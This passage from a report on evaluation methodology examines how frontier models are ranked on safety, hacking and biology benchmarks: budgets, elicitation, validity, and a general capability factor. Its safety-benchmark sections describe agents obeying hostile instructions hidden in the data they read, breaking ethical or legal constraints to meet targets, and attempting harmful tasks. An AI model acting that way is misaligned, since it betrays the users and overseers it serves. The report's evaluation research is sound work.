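McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from the usual published level to their own limit added very different amounts:

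| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (software problems) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The budget is therefore much more likely to affect the models' ranking on some tests than on others. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones generally kept improving, so a small budget could hide much of the newer models' lead. All ten models that attempted AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

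To check whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare success at the limit with success at half the limit:

slope = (S(limit) − S(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

If a model solves 45% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 48% with 50 million, its score rises by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens (3/log₁₀ 2). McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point as weak growth. If the leading model has levelled off and a close rival is still improving with more tokens, their order is provisional.

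The share of attempts that reach the limit is a less reliable sign that a model needs a larger budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached the limit on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed, and another on 19%. Substantially increasing the first model's budget made almost no difference.

### Tokens, money and time

Even an equal budget can mean different things. Near the top of BB Arena's ranking, two models with almost the same score used very different resources:

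| | Exercises solved | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 0.7 billion | $923 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 4.7 billion | $33 |

An equal token limit would favour Opus, and an equal spending limit would favour DeepSeek. Money is probably the better unit for judging what an attacker could afford, although prices change. An attacker in a hurry might care more about time.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to spend the budget on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts raised average success from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose slightly, but three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts. Splitting the budget could therefore help older models catch up.

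METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning. Their ranking depended on how much time they had. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents.

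The results may differ for today's models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR has also proposed a way to find the budget at which the crossing occurs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a person produce the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. A similar calculation for two AI models would show which one leads at a given budget.

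### More effort on one's own model

A developer may spend weeks improving the prompts and tools for its own model, then run a rival's model with default settings. Some of the resulting lead may be luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 6 points too high on average, so an equally capable rival tested with only one prompt will appear about 6 points worse on average.

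Testing the chosen prompt again on new tasks removes the effect of luck, but the model still has the advantage of a better prompt. To remove that advantage too, the evaluator has to put similar effort into finding a prompt for the rival model.

Wang and Heckel's study gives an idea of how much unequal preparation can affect scores. They compared a mathematics model with several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original.

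Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same two rounds of training. The first used one question with its answer. The second used the test questions without their answers and rewarded each model for giving its own most common answer. The average gap almost disappeared, although versions trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage.

The published leads may still have been accurate, because the extra training may have given the original model abilities that the other versions already had. The result therefore reflects potential more than present ability. But the published gap would have badly misled someone choosing a model to adapt.

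Evaluators can choose between two reasonable standards for a fair comparison. They can give every model identical prompts, tools and limits, which is easy to check but may suit one model better, or they can spend the same effort adapting these to each model, which is fairer in principle but harder to verify. McFadyen and colleagues chose identical, deliberately simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what the models can do. An evaluator with enough money could report results under both standards and treat the order of any two models as unresolved if it differs between them.

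A developer that wants the EU exemption for models no more capable than a safe reference model has the opposite incentive, to elicit less capability from its new model. The EU code limits this by requiring elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches the abilities of people who might misuse the model.

### What a fair comparison must disclose

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from an overly restricted one. A reader who wants to judge the order of models needs to know more. For each model, a report should state:

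- the exact version, its reasoning setting and which safeguards were on
- any fine-tuning before the test, and the data used for it
- the limits on each attempt, and whether token counts include input and reasoning as well as output
- the number of attempts, and whether the model learned if an answer was wrong and could try again
- the number of refusals and how they affected the score
- the number of prompts and scaffolds that the evaluators tried, and how they chose among them
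- the success rate at several budgets.

The rules for retrying can matter as much as the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised their success rate by 9 points without feedback on whether they were right, and by 25 points with it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but less so for a biological protocol that takes weeks to test in a laboratory.

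Some of this information is available only from the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

Many developers have disclosed much less. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies said about elicitation for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it used them where relevant, but did not specify in which tests. Google DeepMind described its scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Scores from those five companies' own tests are therefore a poor basis for ranking their models against anyone else's, and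 an evaluator who needs that ranking should retest the models under known conditions.

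## Comparing the order with the orders other tests give

Suppose a virology test has passed every check so far. Its variants rank the models in the same order, its questions work the same way for every developer's models, and the evaluators brought out each model's full ability. The test might still measure general reasoning more than virology. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the test's order of models with the orders other tests give.

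### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists say a test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of other things. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a new measure needs both, so a test can fail by agreeing too closely with tests of other things.

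Campbell and Fiske also placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Comparing a virology quiz with a reworded version is therefore close to a reliability check, while comparing it with laboratory work would be much closer to a validity check.

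Every test combines a subject with a method, such as multiple choice, and both influence the scores. Separating their effects takes at least two subjects and two methods. Suppose a group of models takes question sets and agent tasks in virology and hacking, with these rank correlations:

| | Virology questions | Hacking questions | Virology tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking questions | 0.80 | | |
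| Virology tasks | 0.60 | 0.55 | |
| Hacking tasks | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The two virology tests correlate at 0.60 and the two hacking tests at 0.65. Both figures are well above zero and higher than those for pairs that share neither subject nor method (0.50 and 0.55). Campbell and Fiske's criteria also require them to exceed the correlations between tests that share a method but not a subject. They don't in this example, where the two question sets correlate at 0.80 and the two sets of agent tasks at 0.75, so the method affects the order more than the subject does. With three or more subjects, the criteria also require the subjects to show the same pattern of correlations under every method.

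Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching part of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The data provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Psychologists later built statistical models that estimate the effects of subjects and methods together. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these often fail to produce a solution and proposes a version closer to the original guidelines. Because an AI evaluator has few AI models to compare, a plain table of correlations is probably the better starting point.

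### The general capability factor

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A single dimension of overall ability, called the general capability factor, explains much of the variation in their scores.

General ability can make a test look more valid than it is. Suppose general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in models' scores on a virology test, specific skill in virology for 10%, and chance for 9%. Two such tests would correlate at 0.81 + 0.10 = 0.91. A hacking test with the same proportions, whose specific skill is unrelated to virology, would still correlate at 0.81 with each of them. An evaluator who saw only the 0.91 would think the two virology tests confirmed each other, although most of their agreement comes from general ability.

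Rank preservation can also be high when a test measures nothing specific to virology. If virology knowledge accounted for none of the variance in scores and general ability accounted for 91%, two versions of the test would still correlate at 0.91. Rewording the questions would leave the models in nearly the same order because both versions would rank them by general ability.

A model can get a stable score without having the ability being tested. In the R-Judge benchmark, models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the main metric, F1. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model that always answered "unsafe" would keep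 its score however the evaluator reworded the records.

The general factor is large in current data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the rank correlations between benchmarks were all positive and averaged 0.79. One dimension explained 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor explaining 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its scores came from the same leaderboard, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result.

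The size of the factor depends on the models and benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one dimension explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. But it also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, possibly calculated from very few models. The number of factors is also open to dispute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an early analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension had correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so the factors were far from independent.

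Including both old and new models in the pool tends to make the general factor look stronger, because newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Among closely matched frontier models, specific strengths probably matter more.

### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) popularized the objection that safety tests may measure general ability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains. If truthfulness scores rise whenever models get bigger, a developer can claim progress on safety without doing any safety work.

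Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capabilities score:

1. They collected models' results on 14 general benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and put every benchmark on the same scale. Call this table of results A.
2. They calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks, which gives a matrix C.
3. They found the direction v that captures the most shared variation, which satisfies Cv = λv for the largest possible λ.
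4. They used the entries of v as weights. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total, Av.

The capabilities score explains a share λ/m of the variation in the rankings, where m is the number of benchmarks. This share was 72% for 24 base models and 71% for 22 chat models. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark.

Among chat models, the correlation was 0.83 for TruthfulQA and 0.80 for a test of ethical judgement. For WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, it was −0.87 in biology, −0.86 in chemistry and −0.87 in cybersecurity. The WMDP correlations are negative because the study counted hazardous knowledge as unsafe, and more capable models had more of it. A correlation of −0.87 leaves only about a quarter of the variation in ranks (1 − 0.87² = 0.24) to be explained by everything else, including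 chance.

Ren and colleagues warn of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two measures are different because they have different names. WMDP could be an example, but a high correlation doesn't prove it. Strong students usually do better than weak ones on both chemistry and history exams, yet the exams test different subjects. Dangerous knowledge may likewise grow with general ability. Ren and colleagues themselves say that dangerous capabilities that increase with scale are still worth measuring.

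The correlation shows that WMDP's order adds little to the order from general benchmarks, at least for the models of 2024. The added information matters most for an unusual model, such as a small one trained heavily on biology. A general benchmark could rank that model near the bottom even if it answered virology questions better than the top-ranked models.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas on a much larger scale. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured. Seventeen tested capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and the other 39 tested seven aspects of safety, such as refusal, bias and privacy.

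They excluded four benchmarks on which the leading models scored barely higher than the typical model, and four on which models often lost points for the format of their answers. For the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models.

The average correlation between tests in the same group was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. Many pairs of refusal or bias tests had correlations near or below zero.

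But the capability tests failed the other half of the standard. Leaving out summarisation, two benchmarks from the same group agreed no better on average than two from different groups (a difference of 0.00). For example, two reasoning tests agreed about as well as a reasoning test and a knowledge test. A strong general factor would produce this result. Desai and colleagues did not remove that factor, so it could still be masking specific differences.

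The results for individual answers were similar. The researchers predicted whether held-back answers were right, using either one ability for both tests in a pair or a separate ability for each. They measured how often the prediction was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Using separate abilities improved this measure by about 0.012 within the capability groups and 0.032 within the safety groups. The largest improvement, 0.062, was for pairs of one refusal test and one over-refusal test, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal.

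The main results do not depend on old models. The gap between capability and safety tests was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole model families instead of single models.

### The effect of answer format

Desai and colleagues also tested whether a test's method affects the order more than its subject does. The clearest evidence that it does comes from the bias tests. Results for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed far better than results for the same kind of bias from two different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations.

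A regression on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks estimated how much a shared subject and a shared answer format each contributed to agreement between benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers that software matched to a key, and free answers that an AI model judged), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. When the formats were grouped into two, judged by an AI model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of subject disappeared.

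The result with two formats is weaker evidence than it looks, because sorting the tests by format is almost the same as sorting them into refusal and capability tests. Every AI-judged test in this comparison was a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests used an AI judge. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, is stronger evidence. It ranked models more like the other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests.

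When two multiple-choice virology tests rank models in the same order, the agreement may come partly from their shared method. Agreement between a multiple-choice test and an agent task is better evidence that both measure virology, because their methods have less in common.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. On tests with a correct answer, Desai and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. Its rank on WMDP therefore depended on its willingness to answer as well as its knowledge.

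### Safety tests that rank models differently

Most safety tests measure what a model tends to do, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what it can do. Two safety tests may also measure different tendencies. A model that refuses to help a criminal may still obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email. Similarly, a model that is good at hacking may know little virology. If two such tests rank models differently, that does not show that either test is bad.

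Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, gave twelve models four tests. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys hostile instructions hidden in the data it reads. In the results below, a higher score is less safe, and the brackets give 95% intervals:

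| Model | AgentHarm | ODCV-Bench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 (0.60–0.84) | 0.67 (0.56–0.76) | 0.40 (0.34–0.46) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 (0.01–0.13) | 0.36 (0.26–0.47) | 0.50 (0.43–0.56) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 (0.01–0.13) | 0.24 (0.16–0.34) | 1.00 (0.98–1.00) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 (0.02–0.16) | 0.12 (0.06–0.20) | 1.00 (0.98–1.00) |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Its last place on AgentHarm is clear, since no other model scored above 0.20. Its first place on AgentDojo is less certain because its interval overlaps slightly with those of two other models.

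Kendall's W, which is 1 when several tests give identical orders, was 0.10 across the four tests (p = 0.94). Unrelated orders from four tests would give about 0.25 on average, so there is no sign of agreement. However, only 11 models had results on all four tests, and ten of them scored zero on InjecAgent, so that test could hardly rank them.

The AgentDojo results are also odd. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed nearly every hidden instruction on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. Li and colleagues think this is because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including hostile ones. The scale may instead be reversed, because the researchers calculated the AgentDojo score as one minus the benchmark's "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, Grok would be the least safe model on all three tests in the table, and the correlation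 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench would change from −0.53 to +0.53. Someone should check this before citing the study as proof that safety tests conflict.

The study illustrates the limits of rank preservation whichever way the scale runs. AgentDojo has several simulated workplaces, such as a bank and a travel agency. The models ranked similarly in the four workplaces that most of them completed, with a Kendall's τ of 0.76 to 0.92 between workplaces. An evaluator who treated these workplaces as variants would have found the order well preserved and missed its disagreement with other tests.

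### Changing the judge

Tests said to measure the same tendency can disagree. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five benchmarks that take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of harmful requests and a scorer, which is an AI judge with instructions for rating the answers. The researchers ran 13 open models on every set of requests and scored the same answers with every scorer, which gave 25 pairings of request set and scorer.

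One scorer rated 97% of answers to its own requests as unsafe, while another rated only 12% of answers to those requests as unsafe. The researchers left the first scorer out of their ranking analysis because its scores barely differed between models.

In the remaining combinations, a model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine rank positions, and two other specialised models spanned six each. The safest and least safe models moved much less. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, and two models whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse always ranked among the four least safe.

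Changing the scorer moved a typical model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did (median standard deviation of 0.155 versus 0.099). But this was true for only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

They also compared agreement between benchmarks on one type of harm with agreement between types of harm within one benchmark. Campbell and Fiske's standard requires the first to be higher. Fraud barely met it, with correlations of 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 within one, and malware narrowly missed it, at 0.78 and 0.81. With 13 models, differences this small mean little. Privacy clearly failed, at 0.29 and 0.69. A likely reason is that the benchmarks define a privacy violation differently, whereas most people would recognise instructions for fraud.

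Dangerous-capability tests with a definite result, such as a captured flag, avoid much of this problem. An evaluator who uses an AI judge to grade laboratory protocols should rank the models again with another judge.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Two tests can also rank a small group of models differently by chance. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm. The correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between being too suspicious and too compliant, but with 18 models it was +0.02.

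If two orders are unrelated, Spearman's coefficient has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. This is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. The early result was only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. The later figure is also uncertain, as leaving out a single developer could give a value anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

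The study also found that a model can score as safe because it lacks ability. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so its ranking reflects both how willing models are to attempt such tasks and how well they can do them. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable, which recognised only 4% of the harmless records on R-Judge.

### Removing the general factor

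To find out whether two virology tests share anything besides general ability, an evaluator can remove that ability from both and compare what remains:

1. Give every model a general capability score from benchmarks that don't include virology, for example by Ren and colleagues' method.
2. Rank the models on this score and on each virology test.
3. Predict each model's virology ranks from its general rank with a simple regression.
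4. Subtract the predicted ranks from the actual ones. A model that ranks higher than predicted has an unusual strength.
5. Correlate the remainders from the two tests.

The result is a partial correlation. If r_xy is the correlation between the two tests, and r_xg and r_yg are their correlations with the general score, it is approximately

(r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)).

In the earlier example, each test has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. Controlling for general ability reduces the correlation between the two virology tests from 0.91 to (0.91 − 0.81)/0.19 = 0.53, and the correlation between virology and hacking from 0.81 to zero. These partial correlations are easier to tell apart than the original correlations.

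Real general scores measure general ability imperfectly. If the score has a correlation of only 0.95 with true general ability, its correlation with each test falls to 0.855. The partial correlation between virology and hacking is then 0.29 instead of zero, because controlling for the score leaves some general ability in both results. The evaluator should therefore compare the partial correlation for two virology tests (here 0.67) with the one for unrelated tests (0.29) instead of with zero.

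Wang and colleagues used this method with a general score from MMLU and GPQA. Across 19 models, AgentHarm had a partial correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, which makes this good convergent evidence. But resampling the developers gave a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97, and a favourable assumption about two models with missing results would extend it below zero. The general score also covers only knowledge and reasoning, so skill at using tools could still affect the results of both tests.

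Removing the general factor makes the orders much noisier, because in the example only 0.10 of the remaining 0.19 is skill in virology and the rest is chance. With about 20 models, one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if it was about 0.62 or higher. Failing to find a partial correlation in a small pool of models is therefore poor evidence that two tests measure different things.

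Some researchers control for release date instead of model size, because developers of leading models seldom publish their models' sizes. In Zhu's study, this lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, so date evidently captures only part of general ability.

Zhu also shows that the answer can depend on the method. Four of the twelve benchmarks were meant to represent paid professional work, but they did not form a separate factor. Three factors still predicted scores on these four benchmarks better than one did, reducing the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on scores scaled to a variance of 1. This advantage held only for linear prediction methods and reversed for methods that use decision trees. Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. Models therefore seem to differ in more than general ability, but not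 in a way that matches the label "economic".

The remainders help show what a test measures, but an evaluator should not use them to decide which model is most dangerous. Suppose a weak model ranks 30th in general and 20th in virology, while the leading model ranks first in both. The weak model has the larger remainder because it does better in virology than its general rank predicts, but the leading model still knows more virology.

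### When there is no trusted standard

Psychologists traditionally check a new test against an already validated one. Desai and colleagues point out that few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated. They therefore compared each benchmark with a group of benchmarks, which reduces the influence of any one bad test but does not help if most of the group share a fault. If five multiple-choice virology tests rank models in the same order and a realistic laboratory simulation ranks them differently, the simulation may still be the best of the six.

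Low agreement is just as hard to interpret when designers have not defined precisely what they want to measure. One biology test might measure whether a model can plan an experiment, and another whether it can work out why an experiment failed. A good evaluation may also need parts that disagree. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not be correlated. If making a weapon takes several distinct skills, a suite should cover them all, and requiring its parts to agree would make it worse.

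Evaluators can partly make up for the missing standard by making models whose order they know. Researchers have already removed dangerous biology knowledge from models while trying to leave other abilities intact, as in *Deep Ignorance*. A sound virology test should rank the original model above the altered one, while a hacking test should rank them about equally. If the virology test also ranks them equally, either the removal failed or the test depends mostly on something other than that knowledge. Examining the altered model's answers on the removed subjects could help show which. This check works best for knowledge, because it is much harder to make two models that differ only in their ability to guide a novice through laboratory work.

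## How cyber and biological tests have ranked the same models

Few published evaluations of dangerous capabilities report scores for the same models on several tests. The most useful are the 2026 hacking evaluations from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Unless otherwise credited, the rank coefficients and confidence intervals below are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

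### Three hacking tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, with leading American models. It includes two current hacking tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards credit for up to 16 milestones toward a full attack using each flaw. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off.

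The third test, The Last Ones, is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports those for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

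| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | The Last Ones, attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% (55.0–59.4) | 65.6% (60.1–71.1) | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% (38.5–42.9) | 70.5% (65.2–75.8) | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% (35.9–40.3) | 48.4% (42.5–54.3) | – |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | – | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% (19.6–23.2) | 39.3% (33.6–45.0) | None |

The brackets give 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide as the standard errors that CAISI prints. The three tests agree as follows:

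| Tests compared | Models | Flips | Kendall's τ | Chance of a τ this high from unrelated orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and CTF-Archive | 4 | 1 of 6 pairs | 0.67 | 17% |
| ExploitBench and The Last Ones | 4 | 0 of 6 pairs | 1.00 | 4% |
| CTF-Archive and The Last Ones | 3 | 1 of 3 pairs | 0.33 | 50% |

Both flips involve the same two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview leads by 16.5 points, with a 95% interval of 13.4 to 19.6. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 leads by 4.9 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 12.5, so Mythos Preview could still be the better model. Pairing the results by task would narrow this interval, but with a typical correlation of 0.5 it would still include zero. On The Last Ones, the intervals for the two completion rates overlap, at 26–88% and 7–65%. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and completed nine in total,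 their counts would differ by at least three about 37% of the time.

The reversal is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the models clearly changes from one test to the other. Mythos Preview has about twice GPT-5.5's odds of success on ExploitBench and about 0.8 times its odds on CTF-Archive. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between these ratios, so the two tests probably measure partly different skills. An evaluator worried about browser attacks has good reason to rank Mythos Preview first, while one interested in a broad range of hacking puzzles should call the two models tied.

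CAISI's standard errors for ExploitBench may be too small. They are the size we would expect from 1,968 independent observations (41 flaws times 16 milestones times three runs), but milestones for the same flaw are related, because a model that cannot trigger a flaw cannot exploit it either. The joint report, published two weeks later, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark, which is 2.6 points higher than before, or almost three of the original standard errors. This also hints that the errors are too small, though the set-up may have changed. If the true errors were three times as large, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 would still be between about 7 and 26 points.

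Versions of a model that share a name can also score differently. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The 6 of 10 in the table comes from a newer version. The earlier version would have tied with GPT-5.5.

### Narrow tasks and whole networks

AISI also has a suite of narrow tasks, each of which tests a specific skill such as reverse engineering. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone technical with little security experience, and eight are at the level of an expert with more than ten years of it. AISI matched two downloadable models with earlier closed models that performed about as well:

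| | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Both downloadable models place lower on the network. We can calculate a rank correlation for these two and the two Opus models if we treat "level" as a tie and assume that Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks. Three of the six pairs then keep their order, none reverse, and three are tied on one test but not on the other. Gamma, which ignores ties, is 1, while τ-b is 0.67 and τ-a is 0.5.

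In all three pairs with a tie, the closed model does relatively better on the network. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 probably also switch ranks between the narrow tasks and the network. AISI describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in hacking, so it presumably scores lower than Opus 4.5, and therefore lower than DeepSeek, on the narrow tasks. But Sonnet 4.5 does better than DeepSeek on the network.

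These differences affect AISI's estimate of how far downloadable models trail the frontier. GLM-5.2 is about four months behind on the narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on the network. A government that uses this gap to estimate how long defenders have to prepare would arrive at about three months less if it relied on the narrow tasks.

AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence for two reasons. It has only a few simulated networks, compared with dozens of narrow tasks. It also cannot tell from a model's progress whether the model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

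The second problem is that the steps form a chain. Two models could be equally good at 31 of the 32 steps, but if one of them cannot do step 12, it will finish with 11 steps and the other with 32. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. On average, it completed 11 steps while Opus 4.6 completed 16. That gap could reflect one missing skill or a general weakness at long tasks, and a second run on the same network would not show which.

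The same difficulty arose in Mythos Preview's first attempts at Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial control systems. The model failed to complete the simulation, but AISI explains that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its failure was therefore not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Evaluators could reduce this problem by also starting some runs partway through the attack, so that one difficult step does not hide a model's ability on later ones.

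"Weaker" here refers to how precisely the network test ranks models. The network still resembles a real attack more closely than a narrow task does, even though it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If larger sets of networks kept ranking downloadable models lower, the narrow tasks would be worse at predicting which model could carry out a whole attack. But AISI did not try to find the best prompts or settings for the downloadable models, and says that this probably understates their abilities slightly. The effect may be larger on long tasks.

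### When scores approach zero or full marks

A test separates models best when they solve a moderate share of its tasks. On a test of 70 medium-difficulty tasks, a model with three times another's odds of solving each task might solve 75% while the other solves 50%. The weaker model would then tie or win about once in a thousand tests. If the tasks were so easy that the models solved 99% and 97%, the weaker model would tie or win about 30% of the time, even though the difference in ability has not changed. This is also true if the tasks are so hard that the models solve 3% and 1%.

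CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has an example from mathematics. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, GPT-5.5 comes first, followed by GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. On problems from another contest, PUMaC, the order is Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. Five of the six pairs flip, which gives a τ of −0.67. Yet all eight scores are between 95.0% and 98.7%, so the two orders are mostly noise, although τ alone could suggest that the contests measure opposite abilities.

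On the most severe level of ExploitBench, Kimi K3 succeeded with none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models succeeded with 20 on average. This clearly separates Kimi K3 from the leaders but would not separate it from another model that scored zero. A model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail on all 41 flaws about one time in twenty. The full score also counts easier milestones, so it ranks models that the top level might not. Kimi K3 reached 32% of the milestones and GLM-5.2 reached 24%.

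The narrow tasks are now too easy for the best models. By May, Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, although human experts would need at least eight hours for each. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the 2.5-million-token limit.

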